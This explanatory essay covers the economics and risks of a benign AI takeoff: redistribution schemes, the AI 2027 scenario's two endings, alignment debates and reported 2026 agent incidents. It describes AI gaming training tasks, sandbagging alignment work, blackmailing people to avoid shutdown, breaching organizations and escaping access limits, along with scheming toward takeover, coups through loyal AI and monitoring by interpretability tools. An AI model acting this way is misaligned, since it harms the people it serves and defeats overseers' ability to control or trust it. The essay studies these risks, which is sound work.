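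That is why Growiec and colleagues favor taxing capital or spreading its ownership. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank such proposals by how much control they give citizens. Under a universal basic income, the government sends everyone cash, and people can protect the payment only by voting. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies and passes on the dividends, which it still receives if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares and can vote as a shareholder. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell these shares, or a few buyers would soon own most of them again.

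| Remedy | Where the money comes from | Who could stop or shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income from a capital tax | Owners of companies, chips and robots | Lawmakers who cut it; owners who move capital abroad |
| Basic income from a token tax | Sellers and users of AI | Lawmakers; AI companies that disguise their prices |
| Basic income from permits | Companies that want to build chips and robots | Governments that loosen or abandon the limits |
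| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares the state owns | Governments that spend the dividends on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Dividends on shares each citizen owns | Governments that seize the shares; company managers who pay no dividends |

Alaska shows how a payment can shrink without anyone abolishing it. The state invests oil money in a fund and has paid every resident an equal dividend since 1982. But politicians fight over the amount, and since 2018 the fund has also covered more than half the cost of running the state government, according to the newsletter *The Economy Runs on Paychecks*. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

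A national fund would also need to start with a lot of shares. OpenAI was reportedly offering the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $185 per American adult, and the yearly dividend would be a small fraction of that. To replace wages, the public would have to own a large part of the economy.

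In Benzell and Ye's simulations (*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, 2024), a basic income funded by one country's corporate tax drives companies away. They also find that universal basic capital helps today's low-skilled people of working age but reduces growth and welfare in the long run, because taxes and transfers discourage useful activity. Land is harder to move than companies, but taxing it would not raise enough for now, since natural resources receive less than 5% of income, according to a figure cited by Growiec and colleagues.

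Governments also depend on wages for revenue. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a RAND working paper, estimates that 84% of US federal revenue comes from labor. The following rough estimates assume that the other 16% rises and falls with owners' income and that tax rates stay the same. If output tripled and labor's share of output fell to 10%, revenue would rise by about half because owners' income would grow so much. If output grew by only 20% and labor's share fell just as far, revenue would drop by about 40%. The most dangerous outcome for public budgets is therefore a lot of automation with little growth, because revenue would fall when people most needed help.

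Even a well-funded payment needs to grow with the economy. If the economy grew by 30% a year, a fixed payment that started at 20% of average income would be less than 1.5% of average income after ten years. Universal basic capital avoids this because dividends rise with profits. A basic income needs a rule that ties it to output or capital income, and owners would have a strong reason to lobby against that rule.

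### AI 2040's citizen's dividend

In *AI 2040*, governments limit how many robots and chips companies can build, and companies bid for permits. The US government pays most of the money from these bids to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". Few Americans still have paid jobs by the late 2030s, so most depend on this dividend.

Accounts of the dividend's size differ. Benzinga reports that it starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and rises to $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, gives $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035 in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that the dividend rises with the production of computing power and that all the dollar figures are adjusted for extreme deflation.

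With that adjustment, a check for $100,000 counts as "$1 million" if robots cut the price of everything a family buys by 90%. But the price of a house by the sea or an hour with a popular human teacher might not fall at all, and the family could afford only a tenth as much of those as the adjusted figure suggests.

The starting amount fits the scenario's other figures fairly well. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a US limit of 80 million robots in 2032 and a price of around $200,000 per robot permit. If companies bought all those permits in one year, they would pay $16 trillion, or about $60,000 per American adult. The total is roughly half of what the US economy now produces in a year, so companies could pay it only if robots were already earning them enormous sums. The dividend is therefore no more plausible than the scenario's economic growth.

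The later amounts are harder to accept. An increase from $45,000 to $1 million is 22-fold in three years, while an economy growing by 85% a year would grow a little over sixfold, so the dividend's share of output would have to more than triple. In Alexander's figures, the dividend grows 64-fold in two years while output grows less than fourfold. Falling prices may account for some of the gap, but it is best to treat these numbers as a way of saying "very rich" rather than as forecasts.

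Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in permits because companies pay before they build anything, which makes payment harder to avoid. The main weakness is that permits are valuable only while the limits last, and the limits depend on the US–China deal. If either country abandoned the deal, most Americans could lose their income as well as the protection the deal was meant to give. The LessWrong reviewer also sees some risk that Democrats would demand strict limits to protect jobs while Republicans would demand loose ones to create wealth. Once most voters lived on permit fees, they would have a financial reason to prefer limits that kept permits expensive.

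### The "intelligence curse"

All these remedies depend on the state continuing to serve people whose work it no longer needs. In a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that it might not, and called this danger the "intelligence curse", adapting the idea of the resource curse. Governments that get their revenue from oil need less from their citizens, and many invest less in education and tolerate less opposition. Governments and companies that get their revenue from AI might need almost nothing from citizens.

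Trammell and Ho make a historical version of the argument. Industrial countries needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities, and those workers could organize strikes if governments denied them the vote. Democracy and the welfare state may have spread partly for this reason. If robots did all the work, a strike would achieve nothing. The book *Job-Less Utopia* argues that a universal basic income "restores livelihood but not agency over production".

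Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labor it doesn't value highly, including the elderly and the disabled. Each wealthy person pays taxes because the law punishes those who refuse, and the others support the law because it binds them too. This arrangement doesn't strictly require poor people to be useful workers. *Job-Less Utopia* also predicts that elections will push governments to correct failures of redistribution.

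The example of pensioners is encouraging but inconclusive. Today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners have working children who would object to cuts. In a fully automated country, by contrast, a small group of owners would pay for everyone else. But almost every voter would depend on the payments, so a politician who wanted to cut them would struggle to win an election. This would protect the payments only if elections still decided who governs, which is doubtful if a few people commanded AI police and soldiers.

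Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely, which suggests that the order of events matters. People have the most bargaining power while employers still need them, so setting up shared ownership before wages fall would be safer than relying on a promise to do it afterward. Trammell and Ho also describe a much more extreme safeguard, in which each citizen owns particular machines and can switch them off, much as a striking worker withholds labor. They acknowledge that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but it shows how much less control a monthly check gives people.

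### Poor countries

A country with no AI companies can't easily tax them, but Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. The eradication of smallpox supports his guess, because it showed that vaccination campaigns can reach people who have few doctors. Simpler kinds of care would probably arrive first, since a vaccine that works after one dose needs little from a local health system, while cancer treatment usually needs scanners and specialists.

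In Amodei's "dream scenario", incomes would grow 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, an average income of $2,000, about the level in sub-Saharan Africa, would reach $12,400 in ten years, close to China's average today. The fastest-growing East Asian economies grew at a little over half that rate in their best years.

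Automation could also keep poor countries from growing rich the way South Korea and China did, largely by making goods for foreign customers with cheap labor and then moving on to more advanced products. If a robot in Ohio can sew a shirt for less than the cost of paying a worker in Ethiopia and shipping the shirt, nobody will build the factory in Ethiopia. Benzell and Ye find that regions that don't adopt AI lose investment and growth, because capital moves to where AI makes it more productive.

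Adopting AI might not be enough either. If foreigners owned the robots and software, much of the income would go abroad. Growiec and colleagues point out that this could even reduce measured inequality inside the country, since fewer of its citizens would be rich. The country would still be poorer than if its citizens owned the robots and software.

AI could instead make poor countries richer by supplying things they lack. People in a village without a doctor or an engineer could consult an AI by phone, and imported goods would get cheaper. These gains don't require anyone to build an export industry first, so they are more likely than 20% growth. But if nobody abroad wanted to hire them, people would still need some way to earn money for imports.

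In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova argues for a global dividend that would share concentrated AI wealth across countries. *AI 2040* includes something similar, with the US government paying an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China, rising to $10,000 by 2035. Even the initial amount would increase the income of someone living on $2,000 a year by 60%. At that level, the payments would cost about $4.8 trillion a year, more than 20 times what rich governments gave in official aid in 2024. American voters would have to approve this while losing their own jobs, which makes it one of the least likely parts of the scenario.

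### When work is optional

If the payments did arrive, people would have to decide what to do with their time. Amodei thinks an activity can be meaningful even if an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He expects people to find meaning mainly in relationships, and to keep taking on long, difficult projects for the sake of achievement.

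Chess offers some support for his view, since computers have beaten the best human players for decades and millions of people still enjoy the game. But people play chess by choice, while many get their daily routine, friends and sense of being needed from jobs they would never have taken up as a hobby. Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally improved well-being without much reduction in work. These trials are weak evidence about a jobless society, because participants could still find work and most of their neighbors had jobs.

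Amodei is also unsure how the economy would work in the long run. He suspects a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. Marketing material for *Job-Less Utopia*, by contrast, describes a future without jobs as desirable, affordable and likely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines a harder version of the problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). People without jobs could still keep fit, learn languages and raise children, but Bostrom asks what would happen if technology removed the practical reasons for doing those things too. He calls this deep redundancy. A pill might keep people fit without exercise, a brain implant might teach them Portuguese overnight, and a robot might be a more patient parent than they are.

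Bostrom still thinks life could be very good. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now and spend their time on beautiful experiences and activities they value for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as mountaineers do when they refuse to take a helicopter to the summit. They would also still have some purposes that a machine couldn't fulfill for them. A woman who promised her mother that she would visit her grave every year couldn't keep the promise by sending a robot.

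Deep redundancy goes far beyond the world of *AI 2040*, where people have lost their jobs but otherwise live recognizable lives. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that people in the late 2030s would feel incredibly wealthy, with new homes built by robots and very cheap goods. He found the social effects much harder to predict. He expects new ideologies to replace the old political factions, some of them based on ideas from AI systems. People would still think at human speed, so society would change more slowly than technology, but perhaps still too fast for many people's comfort.

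William MacAskill sets a higher standard in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for Forethought. He argues that a future of abundance and freedom could still be far worse than the best future people could achieve, because one serious moral mistake might waste most of its potential. For example, a rich and happy human society might depend on vast numbers of digital minds and never notice that they suffer, much as past societies that thought well of themselves accepted slavery.

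His reasoning is easiest to follow if we treat the value of a future as several factors multiplied together, such as how well people treat animals, how well they treat digital minds, and how well they use resources in space. With five such factors, a society that got each one half right would achieve only about 3% of the possible value.

This affects what people should work on now. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. On these numbers, improving the future could add 36 times as much value as preventing extinction, although nobody knows how to achieve all of that gain.

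People who reject MacAskill's scale can reject this conclusion. He measures a future against the best one possible, so a world of ten billion healthy, free and contented people might score very low because it left distant galaxies empty. Someone who thinks such a world already has most of what matters would put its value nearer 90% than 10%. Making survival certain would then be worth 18 percentage points, compared with 8 for perfecting the future. But even people who care nothing about distant galaxies have reason to worry about the suffering of digital minds, since people could achieve a benign takeoff while treating other beings terribly.

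## Where good and catastrophic scenarios part

A benign takeoff and a catastrophic one could look the same for years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a scenario that branches into two endings at a single vote in October 2027. In one, everybody dies, and in the other, people cure many diseases and begin to settle the solar system.

The team wrote the bad ending first, as its best guess, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It then wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. It presents both as forecasts and recommends neither. Because the writers chose what would follow from each decision, the two endings aren't experimental evidence of what those decisions would cause. But writing the second one forced them to work out what would have to go differently for people to survive.

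### The path to the vote

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, but bottlenecks limit the overall speedup in algorithmic progress to a factor of four. By September, its successor Agent-4 makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. China has stolen an earlier model, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

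Agent-4 becomes misaligned because OpenBrain's training rewards success at difficult tasks but can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. As a result, Agent-4 is driven to do successful research and treats its rules as obstacles. It secretly plans to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain.

Researchers then notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment work when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been sabotaging that work. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but these tools sometimes give false alarms. After somebody leaks a memo about this frightening but circumstantial evidence to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

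The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members' votes decide which ending follows.

### The two endings

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives such good advice that politicians and generals come to depend on it. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control, though hardly anyone realizes it.

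Over the next two years, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a shared one. It is supposed to serve both countries, but the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030, the shared system kills people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, and brings in dozens of outside experts. They question isolated copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It then trains Safer-1, a weaker model that has to reason in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its plans. Researchers, with AI doing most of the work, develop a better training method by comparing Safer-1's reasoning with the behavior they want.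 By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned, and a few months later its successors reach superintelligence.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Agent-4 makes its successor loyal to itself | Researchers shut Agent-4 down and train models whose reasoning they can read |
| Who gives the orders | Officials, who soon approve almost anything Agent-5 recommends | A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials |
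| Rivalry | The US refuses China's offer of a pause; the two countries' AIs later combine against people | The race continues; the American AI buys off China's misaligned AI with a share of the resources in space |
| Time to correct mistakes | About two months after the vote | About six months, until people can no longer check the AI's work |
| Outcome | Human extinction | Great wealth, with control of the AI unsettled |

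The two endings describe the economy of 2028 in nearly identical words, so a doctor or an economist that year could not tell from their own work which ending they were in. In both, growth is "stratospheric", new medicines arrive weekly, and AI systems in government handle job losses so skillfully that people are happy to be replaced.

The slowdown is also short. It delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028 in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain uses that time well, but much else has to go right. Researchers have to solve the alignment problem in a few months of intense work. The President has to take computing power away from rival American companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. China's AI has to be weaker than America's and willing to bargain. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this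 ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

Even then, the slowdown ending is a benign takeoff only if the committee gives up its power. *AI 2027* leaves open whether it does. Some members might insist on handing control to Congress, or a faction might use the AI to fake elections or manipulate voters indefinitely. Several of the same forecasters were blunter when they looked back in *AI 2040*. AI Futures Project now says that *AI 2027* predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". That is harsher than the original text, but it fits the ending, in which a world government under obvious American control takes charge and an AI surveillance system watches the public.

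Other scenarios change the starting conditions. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are one month behind, which it describes as closer to the situation at the start of 2026. A three-month detour would then be three times as long as OpenBrain's lead. The scenario also considers whether Agent-4 would resist being shut down, which seems a reasonable concern about an AI that runs the company's cybersecurity. CFG, a European think tank, arranges its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few organizations develop it. It gives them multiple endings and doesn't treat either factor alone as deciding the outcome.

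A takeoff is benign only if at least four conditions hold: the AI is aligned, no small group uses it to seize power, nobody uses it for mass destruction, and people keep their influence once the economy no longer needs them.

### An AI that does what its developers intend

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that alignment would almost certainly fail with anything like present methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI performs well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different sets of goals would produce the same good performance. Evolution similarly favored people who liked sugar and sex because these desires helped them have surviving children. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy the same desires without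 providing many calories or producing children.

On this view, an AI with strange goals might behave well while it was weak, then use the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes once it was strong enough, even if it didn't hate anyone. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei replies that this argument is plausible but not a proof, and that it assumes an AI pursues one goal single-mindedly. He says that models trained on huge amounts of human writing pick up many human-like characters, or "personas", and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a goal from nothing. Optimists rely mainly on this idea. If training selects a decent person's character, ordinary norms such as honesty and not hurting people come with it, and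 developers don't have to specify each one.

The evolution analogy looks weaker when applied to such a model, because evolution did not start from human writing about ethics. But human writing is also full of tyrants and murderers. Amodei worries that an AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve extermination for killing animals. It might even conclude that it was playing a video game whose aim was to defeat everyone else. He rejects the argument from first principles that disaster is inevitable, or even probable, but he thinks misalignment has a real chance of happening.

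Both optimists and pessimists can cite one of Anthropic's experiments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks, but some tasks made cheating possible. Claude cheated, seemed to conclude that it was a bad person, and then behaved destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help researchers find flaws in the tasks. This explanation of Claude's behavior makes sense in human terms and the fix was easy, as optimists would expect. But few people would have thought of such a strange fix beforehand, and Amodei suspects that training contains many more traps like this one.

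Optimists also expect developers to fix faults as people use the AI. This works well for faults that show up often and do limited damage. If an AI gives dangerous medical advice once in every 10,000 conversations, a million conversations will produce about 100 bad cases for the company to study. But if an AI would betray people only when it was sure of winning, even a billion conversations would produce no cases to study, and after the first betrayal it would be too late to fix the fault.

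Testing before release might catch a fault like that, but only if the AI can't tell a test from real use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell. When researchers altered another model's internal activity so that it treated a test as real use, it behaved worse. They discovered this through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Interpretability is therefore a partial solution. In *AI 2027*, similar tools reveal warning signs about Agent-4, and the outcome depends on whether the committee believes the evidence.

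Some people hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as people do. Amodei doubts this because companies train their models with similar techniques, which "may fail in a correlated way". Ten AI systems that share a hidden fault provide little more protection than one.

### Unauthorized actions in 2026

Until recently, most evidence of misaligned behavior came from laboratory tests with invented situations. In one test, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were going to shut it down, and other companies' models often did the same. Critics said the researchers had practically invited this behavior. That objection became harder to make in 2026, when AI agents from more than one company attacked real organizations.

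The largest known case was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. Also in September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported.

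METR concluded that these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. The agents don't seem to have been trying to take over anything. Their behavior is uncomfortably close to the way Agent-4 goes wrong in *AI 2027*, where training for success produces an AI that treats rules as obstacles. The attack is much weaker evidence for the rest of that story, in which an AI hides a long-term plan from its makers for months. Breaking into a company to get a better score is dangerous, but people can notice it.

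In one comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that a more capable model broke the rules more often than an older one, The Next Web reported. In simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model may have been less able to complete such an attack rather than less inclined to try it, but the newer model's greater ability still made the result worse.

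Companies will also sometimes give up a product over such findings. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Optimists can fairly say that people found a fault and acted before the public got the model. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has not released Agent-4 by the time of the vote, and the danger comes from using it inside the company. Shelving a release protects people from that danger only if the company also restricts its own use, as OpenAI partly did when it paused some training and tool use in September.

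Together, the incidents are strong evidence that current training doesn't reliably make agents respect limits. They are also some evidence that companies can detect failures at AI's current level of ability. They don't show whether companies could still detect failures if an AI were better than its overseers at hiding what it did.

### Who commands an aligned AI

Successful alignment makes another danger, dictatorship, worse. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and some of these people refuse when the orders become too cruel. An army of obedient AI systems would remove that limit. Amodei's main fear about military AI is that too few people would have "fingers on the button", so that a handful could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

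Of the possible culprits, he worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance system. Democracies that lead in AI worry him next most, followed by undemocratic countries with large datacenters and then AI companies, including his own.

*AI 2027* describes two ways a few people could use control of AI to take control of a country. A company head and some security staff might secretly train an AI to be loyal to them and have it train its successors the same way, until the army and the government depended on AI that served the plotters. Or a president might openly claim command of the country's military AI and then order it to make the next generation loyal to the president personally. Each step of the second route might be legal.

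Developers could also train AI to obey the law, refuse to help with coups, and stay out of constitutional disputes. In the slowdown ending, every committee member can read the records of how the others use the AI, which makes it hard to plot with the AI's help. Hidden loyalties are also easier to find in an AI that reasons in English. These protections are sensible, but the people they restrain would have to agree to them and keep them in place. In the scenario, they work mainly because the committee is divided and its members fear one another.

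Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies lead in powerful AI, but a large lead would also give the leading government or company more power to abuse. He acknowledges this risk and calls for firm bans on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He argues that sharing the lead among rival powers wouldn't remove the danger, because each could still use AI to repress its own people permanently.

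### Keeping weapons out of reach

Spreading AI widely would make it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but it would also give more people the means to kill. According to Amodei, so few people have tried to start a plague because those with the skill to make a biological weapon have probably spent years earning a doctorate and have careers to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers at random lack the discipline to learn how. An AI that guided an unskilled person through every step would let them make such a weapon without years of training.

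By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI might already double or triple someone's chance of success in some relevant areas. The company responded by adding filters that block dangerous answers. On some models, these filters raise running costs by close to 5%. No rule requires them, so a competitor could save that money by leaving them out. Other barriers are weak too. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 flu virus.

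In his view, the best objection is that very few people would actually try. Biological attacks take months, can infect the attacker, and don't suit the fantasies of most violent people. That lowers the risk, but maybe not enough. Suppose 100 people in the world tried over a decade, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. If safeguards cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 10%.

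A successful attack wouldn't necessarily end a benign takeoff, since societies have recovered from terrible plagues and AI could help design vaccines quickly. But Amodei and *AI 2027* both mention a potentially worse threat called "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which existing organisms might be unable to digest or fight off. Scientists disagree about whether anyone could make it soon and what it would do, but in the worst case it could destroy all life on Earth. Even a smaller attack could do lasting political harm if frightened voters accepted permanent AI surveillance in return for protection.

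### Influence without usefulness

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI obeys its user, nobody seizes power and no terrorist succeeds. It extends the "intelligence curse" argument from governments to the economy and culture. People would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases might also count for less, because AI would increasingly shape what they read, buy and vote for.

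For example, a bank might find that its managers lose money whenever they overrule the AI's lending decisions, so its directors tell them to stop. Other banks have to follow or lose customers. A ministry then lets AI write banking rules because no official understands the new loans well enough. Each decision is reasonable, and no AI has disobeyed anyone, but after a few years no person decides who gets credit. If the results became bad for people, it would be hard for them even to find out why.

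This doesn't depend on any one breakthrough, so there may be no leaked memo and no vote. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic necessities. It places much of the remedy outside AI companies, in how societies adopt AI and provide for people, so even a perfectly aligned model wouldn't be enough.

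*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose their place in society. The criticism is fair, because workers who lost their jobs might vote for limits on AI, and customers without wages would buy less from the companies that automated. Either could interrupt AI progress.

Whether this would save people depends on when they acted. While they still had bargaining power, the harm would be small and AI would be making many things cheaper, so they might see little reason to use that power. Governments might also hesitate to slow adoption, because they could fall behind other countries. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems possible but far from inevitable, and easier to avoid than sudden disempowerment because people would have years to change course. Kulveit and colleagues agree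 that people could avoid the gradual kind, though they think this would take international coordination, broad regulation and new research.

### Multiplying the conditions

A common argument against expecting a benign takeoff multiplies these conditions together. If each of the four has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

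The arithmetic is right, but the conditions aren't independent. All four would probably be more likely to hold in a world with careful companies, capable governments and little rivalry than in a reckless one. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and each condition has a 95% chance of holding in the careful world and a 65% chance in the reckless one. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold rises to about 50%.

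The conditions can also work against each other. Better control over AI makes a dictator's job easier, and wider access to AI protects people from dictators but helps terrorists. If each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four could be anywhere from 20%, if no two failures ever happen together, to 80%, if all four always do. The 41% estimate is correct if the conditions are independent, but there is no particular reason to prefer it to other values in that range.

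Breaking a scenario into steps can also make catastrophe look unlikely. For an AI takeover, training has to produce dangerous goals, tests have to miss them, and the AI has to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of a takeover is only 12.5%. But a takeover is one of several ways to fail. If there were four independent ways, each with a 12.5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 41%. Breaking only one side of the question into steps therefore tends to make that side look improbable.

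It is better to estimate how likely each condition is if the earlier ones have held. This also shows where people disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is so unlikely to succeed that the other three conditions hardly matter. If alignment had a 5% chance of success, a benign takeoff could be at most 5% likely, however wisely governments behaved. Amodei thinks people have good odds if they act decisively and carefully, and he spends much of his essay on terrorists, dictators and jobs. The 2026 incidents are evidence that alignment was not nearly solved, but they don't settle which of these two views is closer to the truth.

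Multiplying the probabilities also treats every failure as final, although some are easier to repair than others. A country can rebuild after an attack, and voters can reverse a bad law while their votes still count. Nobody could retrain a superintelligence that had already taken control of the datacenters. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people are celebrating during the only months when they could still reverse the vote, from October to December.

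## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a benign takeoff would cure most diseases, delaying it would let some people die who could have been saved. Philosophers and economists have modeled how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking to prevent those deaths. Their answers range from launching superintelligence immediately to waiting for decades, mostly because they make different assumptions about whose lives count and what a delay would achieve.

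### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculates how many possible lives delay would lose if people eventually settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

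This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades removes a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction removes all of it. The expected value of the future is roughly proportional to:

chance of survival × (length of the future − delay)

If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years. A delay of a century would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just 0.00001 percentage points.

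Delay is only worthwhile if it lowers the risk, though. A pause that changed nothing would lose a little value, and people might destroy themselves in some other way while they waited. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-time risk of launching superintelligence with the yearly risk from everything else. Waiting is worthwhile as long as, each year, safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than other dangers lower the chance of survival.

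Suppose safety work reduces the remaining risk of launching an AI system by 10% each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. People should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1%, which takes about 38 years if it starts at 50%. If the other dangers were five times as large, people should launch when the risk falls to between 4% and 5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that people who care only about their own survival have reason to accept a higher risk. A new safety technique might persuade them to launch a system they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

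Some people don't think that failing to create trillions of future people is a loss. *Astronomical Waste* also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which the main duty is to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone with this view has a reason to hurry, because people alive today will die of old age if the technology comes too late. Bostrom first worked out how much they should hurry in his 2026 paper.

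### The 97% calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the patient will die without the operation.

The average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any given year. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk at that level, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everybody immediately. Launching gives the higher life expectancy if:

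(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) ≈ 97%

At a risk of 90%, for example, launching gives an average of 140 more years and refusing gives 40.

The arithmetic is correct, but a higher average doesn't make a gamble acceptable. By the same standard, a deal certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would be better than leaving everyone alone, since the average would be 56 years. Heart patients also choose surgery for themselves, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for eight billion people. Bostrom says his models don't, on their own, support any particular policy.

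The risk x also covers only deaths. If a superintelligence took permanent control but kept people healthy, that outcome would count as a success in the calculation, although it would be a catastrophic takeoff. Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone.

More generally, if success is worth k times as much as refusal, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 1/k. In the main example k is 35. Bostrom gives the 97% and 33% in this table, and the other figures follow from his formulas:

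| What success brings and how people value it | Highest risk worth taking, if the choice is now or never |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40, with every year worth the same | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with extra years worth less and less | 93% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same discount, and life after success is twice as good | 72% |
| The same discount, life twice as good, and extra years worth less and less | 61% |
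| 60 years instead of 40, with every year worth the same | 33% |

Discounting has the largest effect because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as one today. But if life after success is much better, discounting can favor speed, since impatient people want the better life to begin soon.

The diminishing value of extra years of life makes less difference here than one might expect. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics in which a life twice as long is about 1.7 times as good. This estimate also represents risk aversion, so someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, but would accept if the chance of death fell to 39%. Most people seem much more cautious than that. A more cautious person might value 1,400 years only a quarter more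 than 40 years, and would then accept at most a 20% risk of death to get them.

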